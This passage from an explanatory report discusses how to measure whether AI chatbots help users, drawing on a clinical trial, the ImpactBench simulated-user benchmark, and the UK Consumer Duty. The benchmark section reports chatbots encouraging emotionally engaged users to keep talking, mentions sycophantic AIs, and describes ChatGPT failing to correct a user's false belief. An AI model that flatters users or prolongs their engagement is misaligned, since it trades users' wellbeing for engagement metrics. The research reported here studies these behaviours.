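| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | None |
| Experts judged the diagnosis appropriate | – | – | Adjusted odds ratio 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts judged the treatment plan appropriate | – | – | Adjusted odds ratio 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

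*Ranges are 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio below 1 means that the event was less likely with AI.*

Experts clearly preferred the care that clinicians gave with the tool. Patients were equally satisfied with or without it, and the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the estimate favoured the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians.

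If the experts were right, AI Consult brought an improvement that patient satisfaction did not reflect, and a company that judged the tool by satisfaction might have scrapped it. Patients could judge the clinician's manner and the length of the visit, but the tool barely changed either.

The trial doesn't show whether the experts' marks predict recovery. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Even a simple trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would take more than 100,000 patients.

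Good advice may also have failed to help patients because clinicians didn't follow it. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. A trial of outcomes can measure the combined effect of the advice and how people use it, but researchers need records like these to find the step at which good advice failed to produce a benefit.

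### Simulated users

Simulations are far cheaper than trials. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a system that tests chatbots for 809 kinds of behaviour, 460 of them good and 349 bad. For each behaviour, a language model plays a user in six situations, half of them with a teenager, and pressures the chatbot over several messages. Another model then labels whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation. Testing ten chatbots this way takes 48,540 conversations.

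The chatbots showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests. If that encouragement kept the user talking, an engagement metric would count it as a success.

The researchers checked their measurements at several stages. Experts agreed with the judging model in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. This is good evidence that the system detects the intended behaviours, but not that those behaviours help or harm people. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this and says that linking the scores to real outcomes is an essential next step.

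It is debatable whether some of the behaviours are harmful. The chatbots did badly at avoiding harm in physical health, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without a clinician's involvement. Whether that harms someone depends on how good the diagnosis is and whether she would otherwise have seen a doctor. Simulated users can't show whether real users are harmed, and the copies of GPT-4o that played patients in the British experiment poorly predicted how real people fared.

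Researchers could test whether engagement and satisfaction scores predict outcomes by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different scores and measuring the relevant outcome weeks later. For example, they could assign students to learn from chatbots that differ in how often they do the students' work, then set an exam without AI. If students of the higher-scoring chatbots did better in the exam, and the same held for chatbots the researchers had not used before, the score would be a reasonable substitute for the exam. They would have to repeat this for loneliness, health and money, because a score that predicts exam results may not predict other outcomes.

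The three-week trial described earlier may already provide some of the data. It found little difference in well-being between participants who used sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs. Researchers could score those AIs on the benchmark, and a large gap in the scores would suggest that the benchmark exaggerates the effect of flattery, at least over three weeks.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

British financial firms have a legal duty to look at outcomes. The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first brought into force in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give fair value, and communicate in a way customers can understand, but they don't have to guarantee that investments rise in value.

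Firms also have to monitor the results, check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, and deal with any problems they find. At least once a year, a firm's board has to review a report on whether customers are getting good outcomes. A bank with an AI guide to savings might check whether customers understood its suggestions, what fees they later paid, and whether older customers did worse than younger ones.

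The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones, so the duty still applies when a bank replaces an adviser with a chatbot. Since April 2026, its rules have also allowed authorised firms to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting products or actions to groups of customers in similar circumstances, such as people with a lot of cash and no investments. A firm that uses AI for this can track what those customers do with their money, because it holds their accounts.

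The duty's main gap is that it binds only firms the FCA regulates. If a bank's chatbot failed to correct a customer who thought the ISA allowance was £25,000, the bank would be accountable under the duty. ChatGPT made that mistake in the Which? test, but a general chatbot normally falls outside these rules.

The duty also leaves firms a lot of choice about what to measure. The FCA's guidance suggests reviewing customers' files and testing their understanding, but it also lists customer feedback and retention as possible evidence. A firm that relied mainly on feedback and retention would still be judging benefit by satisfaction and engagement.

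### Cost, delay and blind spots

| Method | Cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past experiments | High to build up, low to reuse | Months or years at first, then days | Changes unlike any in the past tests |
| Ratings after the outcome | Low | Weeks to decades | Harm that users never discover, and the role of luck |
| Simulated outcomes | Low | Hours | Facts that the simulator lacks |
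| Doctors' criteria | Moderate | Months to write, minutes to apply | What users leave out, and what they do next |
| Trials with real outcomes | High | Weeks to years | Rare or late effects |
| Simulated users | Low | Hours | How real people behave |
| Duty to monitor | Moderate, and continuous | Up to a year between board reports | Unregulated products and badly chosen measures |

*The costs and delays are rough estimates.*

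A company can combine these methods by using an expensive one on a small sample to check a cheap one. In the mole example, it could invite a random 1% of users who ask about skin to join a study, randomly assign each participant one of two versions of the chatbot, and, with their consent, collect their medical records a year later. If doctors' criteria had favoured the version whose users got earlier diagnoses and fewer needless biopsies, the company would have some reason to trust those criteria for the other 99%. It would have to repeat the study from time to time, especially after training a model on the criteria.
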